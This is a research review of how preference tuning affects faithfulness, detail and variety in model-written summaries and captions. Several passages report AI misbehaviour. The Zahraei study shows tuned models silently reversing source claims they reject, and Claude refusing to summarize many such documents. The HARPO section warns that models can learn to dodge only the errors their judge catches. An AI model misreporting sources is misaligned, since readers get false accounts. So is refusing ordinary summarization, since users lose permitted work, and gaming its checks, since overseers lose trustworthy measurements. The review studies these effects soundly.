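*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) studied human judgments of summaries from data OpenAI had released. It used 5,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and built more pairs from separate quality ratings, including 1,254 pairs of news summaries. GPT-4 judged features such as fluency and the number of facts the source didn't support. Programs measured each summary's length and how much of the source it reused.

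When one summary won against another, each feature found only in the winner counted as beating each feature found only in the loser. The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate the strength of every feature from these results.

| Feature of the summary | Reddit comparisons | News |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the source | 0.074 (1st) | 0.075 (5th) |
| Reuses much of the source | 0.040 (5th) | 0.075 (4th) |
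| Contains no unsupported facts | 0.038 (7th) | 0.030 (10th) |
| Is among the longest quarter, in characters | 0.034 (8th) | 0.088 (2nd) |
| Contains many unsupported facts | 0.007 (last) | 0.006 (5th from last) |

The ratio of two features' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. For news, the odds would be about 3 to 1 that great length beats freedom from unsupported facts. For Reddit posts, the two features were nearly equal in strength.

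In the Reddit comparisons, the feature raters favored least was the presence of many unsupported facts. A single unsupported fact was among neither the most nor the least favored features. Raters apparently penalized a largely made-up summary much more than one with a single wrong detail, such as the wrong town, and a capable summarizer is more likely to make the smaller error.

The ranking doesn't prove that raters like length for its own sake, because longer summaries tend to cover more of the source and this analysis can't fully separate features that occur together. GPT-4 also counted any detail the source didn't mention as a hallucination, which would include true and useful additions such as Mr Juncker's title, so some of the raters' tolerance may have been reasonable.

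### How a small majority becomes a near certainty

Suppose raters compare two captions of the photograph, "A woman leaves home for good" (caption A) and "A woman waits at a bus stop" (caption B). The example is hypothetical, but the effect of tuning follows from the formulas above.

1. The model that best satisfies the RLHF objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β). DPO has the same ideal solution.
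2. Dividing the probability of A by that of B gives π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / β).
3. If a share *p* of raters prefer A, the Bradley–Terry model makes the difference in scores, *r*(A) − *r*(B), equal to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Putting this into the second step gives the result:

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive an equivalent formula and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If 60% of raters prefer the embellished caption, their odds are 1.5 to 1, and the tuned model's odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. This calculation, like the table, assumes that the reference model gave both captions the same probability.

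| Raters who prefer caption A | Odds of A over B after tuning, β = 0.1 | How often the model picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 55% | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 80% | About 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% |

The reference model can reduce the effect. If it wrote the plain caption nine times as often as the embellished one, a 60% majority for the embellished caption would lead the tuned model to write that caption about 6.4 times as often as the plain one.

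The formula amplifies the majority preference, whether raters prefer the plain caption or the invented one. If 60% of raters preferred the plain caption, the model would choose it by 58 to 1. The same formula applies to wording. A 55% majority for "shut" over "close" would make a model write "shut" 88% of the time, although both words are equally faithful to the council's vote. Slocum and colleagues use synonyms as an example of variety worth keeping, and argue that tuning would make a model use one of them nearly always. By their own formula, that requires at least a slight majority or a very small β, because an exact tie stays a tie.

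These figures are probably more extreme than real results because they assume that there are only two possible outputs, that raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, that *p* can be estimated accurately from the training data, and that training continues until it reaches the ideal solution. In practice, a model learns from comparisons spread over thousands of sources, often with one judgment each, so the data can't show that exactly 60% of people prefer a particular caption. The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

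Exaggerating a majority's preference can be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Siding with the majority removes such errors, but it does harm if only the minority checked the picture.

### Do tuned models write less faithful summaries?

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*) directly measured how preference tuning changed faithfulness in one-sentence summaries of Reddit posts. The preference data came from raters who judged overall quality. FactCC, like AlignScore, is an automatic measure of consistency with the source.

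| Model | AlignScore before → after RLHF | Change | FactCC before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 → 73.1 | −11.8 | 43.2 → 41.5 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 → 81.5 | −8.1 | 30.9 → 34.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 91.4 → 90.2 | −1.2 | 73.7 → 64.1 |

For BART and GPT-J, "before" means after SFT on human-written summaries. The researchers did no summarization SFT on the LLaMA model, which Meta had preference-tuned before release. Its drop of 1.2 points therefore measures the effect of further tuning on summary preferences, not the full effect of preference tuning.

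AlignScore fell for all three models, but FactCC rose for GPT-J and fell most for LLaMA. RLHF on general preferences probably made these summaries less faithful, though the two measures' results are too inconsistent to show by how much.

The preference labels seem to matter more than the training method. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson used DPO on pairs of summaries where two automatic measures agreed on which was more faithful, and AlignScore rose for every model they tried. They also tested an earlier method that always labels the beam-search summary as the winner. This lowered AlignScore by about 6 points for GPT-J and LLaMA on BBC articles, but raised it by about 3 points for BART and GPT-J on Reddit posts.

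The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to choose the better overall summary for 500 posts. Summaries from models trained for faithfulness won only 39% to 43% of comparisons with RLHF summaries. When the researchers asked for reasons, they found that the winning summaries contained more detail, some of it excessive, while the more faithful summaries left out details that might have been wrong.

A developer who used GPT-4o-mini to label these pairs would therefore be training on labels that favor the less faithful model roughly 60% of the time, much as the raters did in the caption example. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra detail was unsupported, and some of it may have been accurate and useful.

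Other results are mixed. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B from 18.2% to 23.8% and that of Gemma-2-9B from 7.2% to 9.2%. The paper attributes these increases to ordinary preference data, which reward fluent, confident answers whether or not they are correct. It studies factuality, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

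In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, DPO reduced hallucinations in summaries of recordings. GPT-4.1 had chosen the preferred summary in each pair, and the rejected ones often contained repetition or hallucination. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) found that DPO and a related method, KTO, made LLaMA-7B more factual on unfamiliar tasks than SFT alone did. These studies used different preference data, which may explain much of the disagreement. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports that how well DPO works for faithful summarization depends heavily on the quality of the pairs.

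### When the source contains a claim the model rejects

Preference tuning can also affect whether a model reports a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this with 940 pairs of documents. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in that one stated a claim that models accept and the other stated its opposite.

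Suppose one document says that a herbal tea does not cure diabetes and the other says that it does. A faithful summary of the second has to report that claim, even though it is false. The summary could add a clearly separate note disagreeing with the claim and still be faithful, because the reader could tell what came from the document.

The researchers tested 22 models, including open models saved at successive stages of training. A separate model judged the summaries. The table shows how often summaries were faithful after SFT and after DPO when the document stated the claim that the tested model rejects.

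| Model | Safety-related content | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 90.9% → 36.3% | 93.5% → 75.8% | 94.8% → 94.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 83.2% → 55.4% | 79.4% → 69.8% | 96.7% → 94.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 93.8% → 82.1% | 88.7% → 83.1% | 99.3% → 95.8% |

Safety-related content included health misinformation and social bias. Contested questions came from subjects such as politics and history, where models have no firm answer. When the document stated the claim that models accept, these models were faithful at least 96% of the time both before and after DPO, which shows they could summarize this kind of document.

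DPO also changed how the summaries failed. After DPO, 46.9% of Tulu 3 70B's summaries of the safety-related documents reversed the claim without any warning, up from 6.2%. These summaries contradict the source rather than add to it. Hedging, which a reader would be more likely to notice, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

In a separate test, Zahraei and colleagues took a fixed set of summaries and scored each one with OLMo 3 7B at different stages of training:

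score = (ln *P*(summary | source) − ln *P*(summary)) / length of summary

The score is high if the source makes the summary much more probable. The researchers counted how often a faithful summary scored higher than an unfaithful one of the same document. This rate stayed above 50% at every training stage for all three kinds of content. For safety-related content, it dropped sharply at the DPO stage and ended lower than in the base model, the version before SFT. For the other two kinds, it ended higher than in the base model.

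DPO therefore moved the model toward unfaithful summaries of safety-related content without making it favor them overall. For facts and mathematics, OLMo 3 7B ended up better than the base model at ranking summaries, but it wrote fewer faithful ones after DPO than before. These results are compatible because the ranking comparison starts from the base model, while the table starts from SFT. A model can also rank two existing summaries correctly and then write a worse one itself.

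Zahraei and colleagues suggest that safety data teach models to treat repeating a harmful claim as much worse than misreporting a document. They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B with and without those data. Without the safety data, faithfulness on safety-related documents improved by 7.5 percentage points at the DPO stage. Reversing the DPO labels, so that faithful summaries of rejected claims were preferred, cut the gap between accepted and rejected claims from 21.6 points to 10.7.

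Both experiments support the explanation, but neither accounts for the whole effect. SFT alone had already produced a gap of 9.7 points. The reward model for Tulu 3 still gave the faithful response the higher score in 78.6% of safety-related pairs, compared with 97.4% of pairs about contested questions. This weaker preference for faithfulness doesn't obviously explain why faithful summaries became a minority. Zahraei and colleagues report that pairing the responses differently gave conflicting results.

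The documents' unusually confident tone probably made silent reversals more common. Seven models also summarized 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, and they were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time when they didn't reason first. But most of those failures were hedges, and only 2 of all 4,592 responses, with or without reasoning, silently reversed a claim.

The overall rates also count refusals as unfaithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the safety-related documents with rejected claims, but silently reversed only 1.3%. A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't give the reader a false account of the source.

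Telling models to report only what the document says made most of them more faithful, but a few became less so. Without that instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate note of disagreement. The instruction forbade such notes, and the model's faithfulness on one group of safety-related documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

### What a loss of variety can mean

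Suppose someone asks a model for ten summaries of the council sentence before and after tuning. A loss of variety could take several forms.

| What the ten summaries have in common after tuning | Diversity of wording | Diversity of claims | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open with "The article discusses" | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| All give the vote count, and none gives the day | May barely change | Falls | Unchanged |
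| All give 7 to 4, where two used to give another count | May barely change | Falls | Improves |
| All place the library in Springfield | May barely change | Falls | Worsens |

Most studies don't distinguish these cases. A common measure turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how different the lists are on average:

semantic diversity = 1 − average similarity between outputs

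The score could fall in any row of the table. It depends mainly on meaning, but a shared opening can also make two summaries look more similar.

Karouzos and colleagues used this measure on Llama 3.1 8B, with 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. After SFT on Reddit summaries, semantic diversity was 0.46. DPO on preferences between such summaries lowered it to 0.24. DPO also raised the share of the model's Reddit summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to the human-written ones from 60% to 90%. A developer who looked only at this preference rate would see a large improvement and miss the loss of variety.

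The study mainly tested how well tuning on Reddit posts carried over to news articles. One remedy was to train on synthetic preferences about news. A larger model summarized each article, and the researchers labeled its summary as better than the original human one. The news summaries then did better with the judge, but their semantic diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 with DPO and similar methods. It was between 0.22 and 0.25 with reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own new outputs.

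Some of this loss was in the wording. About 10% of the summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses" and continued with phrases such as "The author argues," compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all used the template, although they still reported different facts. The larger model used it at almost the same rate, so the smaller model's use of it evidently came from the larger one.

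Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how often sentences from different outputs supported or contradicted each other:

logical diversity = 1 − average(probability of entailment − probability of contradiction)

A score above 1 means contradiction was more likely than entailment. Training on the larger model's summaries lowered the score to 0.88, compared with 1.05 to 1.10 for SFT that included news articles. The researchers consider the lower score desirable in summarization because it suggests the model retrieves facts consistently.

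That reading is plausible, since two summaries that give different vote counts can't both be right. But like semantic entropy, the measure can't detect an error that every output repeats. The study didn't check the summaries against their sources, so it's unclear whether the lost claims were mostly errors or accurate details.

### When variety survives

Tuning doesn't always reduce variety so much. Janiak and colleagues applied four preference-tuning methods to LLaMA-7B and generated 16 responses to each prompt. The tuned models were about as varied as the SFT model on an average of three measures, based on meaning, entailment and word sequences. On the meaning-based measure by itself, variety fell for every method except ORPO, which combines preference tuning with SFT, so the apparent loss depends on the measure.

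They also found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 restored much of the variety without making the answers less factual. They suggest this is partly because tuning makes models overconfident, so temperature has less effect on their answers. However, Karouzos and colleagues measured the drop from 0.46 to 0.24 at a temperature of 1, so that setting isn't always enough. The difference may come from the training data, which covered many kinds of instruction in the first study but only summaries in this part of Karouzos and colleagues' study.

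Raising the temperature to increase variety can make text incoherent. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned version of Mistral 7B for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories kept repeating the same name and relationship, such as Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, the characters varied more, but some stories broke down into strings of non-words.

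Whether a drop in the diversity of claims is a fault depends on the task. The repeated name is a loss in a story, where the writer is free to choose it, but every summary of an article about a Dr. Amelia should use that name.

Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that splits the penalty for moving away from the reference into two parts, so that developers can encourage variety without weakening the model's tie to the reference. In their tests, it produced more varied responses than DPO at similar quality, and the responses remained readable at settings where a high temperature produced nonsense. In the simplest case, the method can make a model's choices match the raters' proportions instead of exaggerating them. For the two captions of the woman at the bus stop, the tuned model would write the embellished one 60% of the time instead of 98%. Its captions would be more varied and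 less often wrong, but most would still say that she is leaving home for good.

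## Can training improve faithfulness without making text bare or dull?

Developers can reward a model for text the source supports instead of text raters prefer. But the easiest way for a model to avoid unsupported claims is to make fewer claims. A model trained only for accuracy could describe the photograph of the bus stop as just "A woman" and be accurate. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by rewarding detail or good writing as well as accuracy. Some of their methods have improved accuracy along with detail or writing quality in small open models, although the tests often measure detail and liveliness less well than accuracy.

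### Rewarding summaries that follow from the article

An early experiment of this kind needed no human preferences. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, began with T5, a family of Google models, after training it to imitate the BBC summaries in XSum. The model wrote a summary, and an entailment classifier estimated the probability that the summary followed from the article. Training then adjusted the model to raise:

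(1 − α) × ln *P*(article entails summary) − α × ln(π / π₀)

As in RLHF, the second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and α sets its strength. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. People judged 100 summaries from each version. The two trained versions also used different sampling temperatures.

| | Before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
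| Supported, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Contains the important information, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

With the weaker penalty, the summaries became 18% shorter and used more of the article's own words, so the model became more faithful partly by saying less. But people thought the shorter summaries gave the important information better. The model had learned from journalists' sentences full of details that the article didn't repeat, and leaving out some of those details probably helped.

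Copying is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. In the controls that Ladhak and colleagues built, a six-point increase in copying accompanied a gain of at most about five points in faithfulness, whereas the human rating here rose by 29 points. The comparison is rough because the datasets and the raters' instructions differed.

Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classifier verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail such as a time, place or reason. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". One revised summary omitted that police suspected two people of manslaughter and changed the age of the boy who had died from three to four. The classifier accepted this version, although it was less informative without the offence and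 at least one of the two ages must be wrong.

The summaries from the smallest T5 model, with 220 million parameters, shrank to half the length of the journalists'. This raised the classifier's score but did not make them good summaries. Summaries from the two larger models changed length only slightly under the same settings.

On Reddit posts, the researchers compared their method with an earlier OpenAI model trained on human preferences. The OpenAI model's summaries averaged 37.1 tokens, and the classifier accepted 94.6% of them. The acceptance rate for the researchers' model rose from 94.1% to 99.4% after entailment training, while its average summary length fell from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. The two kinds of reward produced summaries of quite different lengths, and neither shows how much detail a reader wants.

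### How HARPO rewards good writing

Training a model to remove details does little harm in a one-sentence summary, but it could make a model that also has to write stories worse at them. Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested this in *HARPO*. They trained a reward model to mark unsupported spans, mainly with examples from RAGTruth, and to choose the better of two pieces of writing. They then used it to train other models on a mixture of summarization, question answering and creative writing.

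The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The first two columns of results give the share of outputs in which the reward model detected a hallucination.

| Training | Summaries flagged | Answers flagged | Creative-writing score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Against hallucination only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
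| For writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

Training for one goal alone badly damaged the other. When training rewarded only writing, the share of flagged summaries more than tripled, though that of flagged answers fell slightly. HARPO improved on the original model on every measure. It did the same for four other Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but the gains in writing were sometimes small. For Qwen2.5-3B, the creative-writing score rose only from 2.33% to 2.66%.

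HARPO's reward has two parts. The hallucination reward, *H*, is 1 if the reward model flags nothing. Otherwise it is negative:

*H* = −(length of flagged text / length of response)

The writing reward, *W*, comes from comparing the response with a reference answer. HARPO adds it only if the reward model has flagged nothing:

gated reward = *H* + *W* if nothing is flagged, and *H* otherwise

The simpler alternative in the table always counts both, with *W* on a scale from 0 to 1:

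averaged reward = (*H* + *W*) / 2

Suppose a model writes four summaries of the council's vote. The writing scores here are invented, and both rewards use the same scale for *W*.

| Summary | Flagged text | *W* | Gated reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively, nothing flagged | 0% | 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Plain, nothing flagged | 0% | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Plain, with a short invention | 2% | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
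| Lively, with a longer invention | 10% | 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.35 |

Both rewards rank every unflagged summary above every flagged one. Under the average, a flagged summary scores just below 0.5 even with perfect writing, and an unflagged one scores at least 0.5. The two rewards rank flagged summaries differently. The average scores the lively summary with the longer invention much higher than the plain one with the shorter invention, while the gate scores the plain one slightly higher.

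This matters because training compares a group of the model's responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every response in a group contains an invention, the averaged reward can push the model toward a livelier style even if that style brings more invention, while the gated reward can only push it to invent less. Such groups are probably uncommon, because the reward model flagged only about 7% of Qwen3-4B's test summaries before training. The gate may therefore make little difference except on sources that are hard to summarize.

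### Which kind of task comes last

HARPO also changes the mix of tasks during training. Creative writing makes up about 95% of the examples at the start and 5% at the end, and the rest are summarization and question answering. Yu and colleagues compared this order with its reverse and with a fixed mix.

| Order | Summaries flagged | Answers flagged | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing first | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% |
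| Fixed mix | 4.09% | 1.17% | 23.65% |
| Creative writing last | 9.64% | 1.72% | 34.30% |

The order of training had a very large effect. When creative writing came last, the model hallucinated in summaries more often than it had before any of this training, even though it had the same gate. The simplest explanation is that a model best retains what it practised most recently. But putting creative writing first gave better results than the fixed mix on all three measures, so the order did more than trade one goal for the other.

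This makes it hard to say how much the gate contributes. The gated reward with the fixed mix produced flagged summaries for 4.09% of the 831 test documents, and the averaged reward did so for 3.73%, a difference of 34 summaries against 31. Yu and colleagues write that the averaged version used the same training data as HARPO, but don't say in what order. If it used the fixed mix, nearly all of HARPO's advantage in summarization came from the order, whereas if it used HARPO's order, the advantage came from the gate. They ran each experiment once, so chance could also account for some of the smaller differences.

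### How much HARPO's scores show

The same model was used to supply the training rewards and to identify hallucinations in the test outputs. When Yu and colleagues tested it on human-labeled RAGTruth summaries, it detected only 61% of those with a hallucination. A model trained against such a judge could stop making only the errors the judge catches, and its measured hallucination rate would still fall. The researchers acknowledge the problem of using one judge for both tasks. A second detector or a few hundred human judgments would have helped show how much of the drop from 7.34% to 1.08% was real. The test documents come from Vectara's leaderboard, but the rates aren't comparable with Vectara's because a different detector produced them.

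The writing score isn't fully independent either. It comes from the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, and the reward model learned to judge writing from Arena-Hard data.

The evidence of better writing comes from separate creative-writing prompts, not from the summaries. HARPO therefore shows that a model can become more careful with a source and still write better stories when asked for them. It doesn't show that the summaries became livelier or kept more of the source's content. The only evidence about that is their length. Summaries grew steadily longer with training for writing alone and quickly became shorter with training against hallucination alone. With HARPO, they grew at first and then leveled off. A longer summary may cover more of the source, but it may also just use more words.

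### Separate rewards for accuracy and detail

Caption researchers have measured detail more directly. Ye and colleagues, who developed DCScore, also trained models with one reward for precision and another for richness:

1. A model writes several captions for a picture, and a language model splits them into small pieces of information, as in DCScore.
2. Several open vision-language models say whether each piece is correct.
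3. The researchers build two sets of comparisons. In one, the caption with the larger share of correct pieces wins. In the other, the caption with more pieces wins, whether or not they are correct.
4. One reward model learns from each set, and training raises the precision score plus half the richness score.

The table gives DCScore, which combines accuracy and coverage, for two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model.

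| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.50 | 25.55 |
| Precision only | 25.21 | 26.23 |
| Richness only | 10.03 | 15.11 |
| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 |

Rewarding precision alone barely helped, and rewarding richness alone made the captions much worse, because it rewarded every added detail, whether right or wrong. Combining the two rewards raised the score by 10 to 12 points. For the 7B model, the share of captions naming an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 47.8% to 5.1%. One of the trained models became more specific as well as more cautious, calling two phones a Blackberry and a flip phone where the original had written "cell phone" for both.

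An earlier method, CSR, uses the model's own scores to guide its training. On the same 7B model, it cut the share of captions with a missing object from 47.8% to 15.7%. But its DCScore fell slightly, from 24.50 to 23.70, so measuring only object errors would have made CSR look like a clear success.

The combined reward has an advantage on DCScore because both split a caption into pieces and use a model to check whether each one is correct. But the judge models were different, and the object measure uses neither step, so the improvement probably does not come only from the reward's similarity to DCScore.

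### Why accurate captions tend to be short

DPO trains on pairs of captions, one preferred and one rejected, with no separate scores for accuracy and detail. The model can learn from anything that usually distinguishes preferred captions from rejected ones, including length.

Suppose half of a model's captions have three sentences and half have ten, and every sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error. About 14% of the short captions and 40% of the long ones then contain an error. If a researcher pairs random error-free captions with random flawed ones and trains the model to prefer the error-free ones, the preferred captions average 5.9 sentences and the rejected ones 8.2. Short and long captions are equally accurate per sentence, but the model can reduce its loss just by writing less.

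Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* by balancing the pairs so that winners and losers had nearly the same average length. In the example, a researcher could discard some of the pairs with a short winner and a long loser. Length then no longer predicts which caption wins, so the model has to learn from other differences.

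The Tencent researchers used this method to train Qwen2-VL-7B to write captions for training other models. In a change to standard DPO, they replaced the frozen reference model with the current model when progress stalled, collected new pairs from it and continued training. The share of captions without a hallucination rose from 48.3% to 77.9%.

They also compared their captions with two existing collections, using 1,000 samples from each dataset.

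| Captions | Average length | Visual details per caption | Share of details hallucinated | Captions with no hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 49.4 | 6.95 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| Tencent's, for the same data | 72.6 | 6.64 | 5.6% | 73.3% |
| CapFusion-120M | 23.5 | 2.58 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Tencent's, for the same data | 80.4 | 6.9 | 5.4% | 73.9% |

Multiplying the number of details by the share that is correct gives about 5.2 correct details per caption for Recap-DataComp and 6.3 for Tencent's version. The figures are 2.2 for CapFusion and 6.5 for Tencent's version. CapFusion and the Tencent captions have nearly the same share of captions with no hallucination, but the Tencent captions contain almost three times as many correct details. Different models wrote the older captions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO or length balancing. It does show that detailed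 captions can have a low error rate.

The first two rows also show a limit of balancing by length. The Tencent captions are almost 50% longer than those in Recap-DataComp but contain slightly fewer details. A model trained on pairs of equal length could still learn to be vague, for example by writing "a large metal structure rises above the trees" instead of naming the Eiffel Tower.

### Building pairs around a missing object

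Another way to control what a model learns is to make the two captions nearly identical. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, did this for objects that models expect to see in a scene. They trained LLaVA-1.5 in both sizes as follows:

1. A program finds an object in a picture, such as a sink in a bathroom, and covers it until an object detector can no longer find it.
2. The model describes the altered picture ten times. The researchers keep the picture if at least five descriptions still mention the object.
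3. They look for two descriptions that begin identically and then differ in one sentence. One version of the sentence mentions something the detector can't find, and the other doesn't.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the sentence without the missing object.

On a separate set of altered pictures, the 7B model mentioned the hidden object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training and 18.8% after. Common mistakes included boats at the waterfront and trains on railroads. A bus at the bus stop would be the same kind of mistake, since the scene makes the object likely even when it isn't there.

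Yang and colleagues also tried training the model to prefer a caption paired with its original picture over the same caption paired with an altered picture. When they added such pairs to an existing dataset, hallucinations fell further, but scores on four tests of general visual understanding fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

They suggest that this happens because DPO penalizes the whole caption. Suppose the caption is "A woman in a blue coat stands beside a suitcase," and the program has covered the suitcase. Training then makes the whole sentence less likely for the altered picture, although the woman and her coat are still visible. The researchers say that models trained this way become brief and reluctant to describe fine details. Training on pairs that differ in only one sentence reduces this effect because it leaves the rest of the description alone.

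### Better alt text from three kinds of comparison

*MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) also uses altered images, to train a model that writes alt text for social media. The model receives an image and the text of the post it appeared in. In most training pairs, the preferred alt text is a Twitter or Pinterest user's own, with the grammar corrected automatically, and the rejected one is a deliberately worse version generated by Google's Gemini. The model also learns to prefer the right image over a noisy copy of it, and the right post over a random one. The full loss combines seven comparisons, some of which change two or all three of the alt text, image and post at once.

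On LLaVA-1.6-7B, MCM-DPO produced alt text that shared more word sequences with the users' own than ordinary DPO's did. People comparing the two preferred MCM-DPO's alt text 39% of the time and ordinary DPO's 10% of the time. But overlap with what a user wrote doesn't measure faithfulness, and users' alt text can be poor or contain things the picture doesn't show. Since people wrote the preferred texts and Gemini wrote the rejected ones, the model could also have partly learned to tell their styles apart.

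To measure hallucination, Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 separately on a general set of preferences about pictures and tested it on AMBER, which measures coverage as well as errors. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 48.6% to 27.9%, while coverage of the objects in the pictures went from 61.0% to 61.2%. This is good evidence that a model can make fewer errors about a picture without leaving out more of it. Ordinary DPO on the same data also kept coverage at 61.0%, but lowered the hallucination rate only to 38.9%. These results are for general descriptions, so they don't show that the alt text became more faithful.

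They also suggest that training with altered pictures doesn't always make a model omit things. The noisy copies in MCM-DPO may cause fewer omissions than pictures with one object covered, because heavy noise hides much of what the caption describes and so leaves less true content for the training to penalize by mistake.

### Teaching a model to use extra context

Some DPO datasets give the model an accurate partial description along with the picture, to help it distinguish a correct continuation from a hallucinated one. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, a paper from August 2026, found that models trained this way hardly used the extra description. They measured how strongly a model preferred the correct response with the description and without it, where *m* is the difference between DPO's implicit rewards for the two responses:

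contextual gain = *m*(with description) − *m*(without description)

With ordinary DPO, this difference was usually close to zero. Models with a larger gain tended to hallucinate less, so the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards the gain directly:

loss = DPO loss with description − λ₁ ln σ(contextual gain) + λ₂ × DPO loss without description

The last term stops the model from increasing the gain just by getting worse when it has no description. This term was necessary, because rewarding the gain without it didn't lower the hallucination rate on AMBER for either of the two models tested.

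The table puts the AMBER results for the three methods together. "Hallucination" is the share of descriptions that contain at least one.

| Method | Base model | Hallucination before → after | Coverage before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM-DPO | LLaVA-1.6 | 48.6% → 27.9% | 61.0% → 61.2% |
| HII-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.5% → 13.5% | Not in the main results |
| HII-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.9% → 11.4% | Not in the main results |
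| Context-calibrated DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.5% → 13.8% | Not reported |
| Context-calibrated DPO | Qwen2-VL-2B | 35.5% → 16.1% | Not reported |

MCM-DPO has the highest remaining hallucination rate, but it is the only method with figures that rule out a loss of coverage. The other methods may have kept their coverage too. Their scores on general question answering stayed close to the original models', but answering questions about a picture doesn't show how much a model mentions when it describes one.

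Much of the improvement in the last two rows came from the training data. With the same data and the extra descriptions but without the new terms, LLaVA-1.5-7B already reached 14.9%. The further drop to 13.8% amounts to about 11 descriptions, since AMBER has 1,004 pictures.

The experiment also shows why coverage matters. Ordinary DPO without the extra descriptions raised Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 35.5% to 39.9%, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the picture fell from 6.2% to 4.2%. This could happen if the model started mentioning more objects, because each description would have more chances to contain an error even though each object was less likely to be wrong. A coverage figure would help to show whether it did, and whether readers got more correct detail.

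### Do these methods spare harmless additions?

None of these methods has a separate category for benign additions, and some can penalize them more than serious errors. HARPO's penalty depends on how much text the reward model flags. Suppose a summary reads "The council voted 7 to 5 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library," and one digit of the vote count is wrong. If the reward model flags only that digit, *H* is about −0.01. Correcting the count but adding "Public libraries lend books" would lower *H* to about −0.29 if the reward model flagged the new sentence. Neither version earns a writing reward, so training would favor the one with the wrong count.

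HARPO also gives the model no explicit signal about when invention is allowed. Its creative-writing prompts have no source document, so almost everything in a good story is missing from the prompt. The creative-writing score rose anyway, which suggests that the reward model left many of those inventions unflagged. But HARPO's tests don't include a task that has a source and also needs invented details, such as writing a story about the photograph of the bus stop.

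HII-DPO's rule concerns objects, so it misses some serious inventions and catches some reasonable inferences. It would miss "She is leaving home for good" because the sentence names no object for the detector to look for. But "She is waiting for a bus" could become a rejected example if the detector found no bus.

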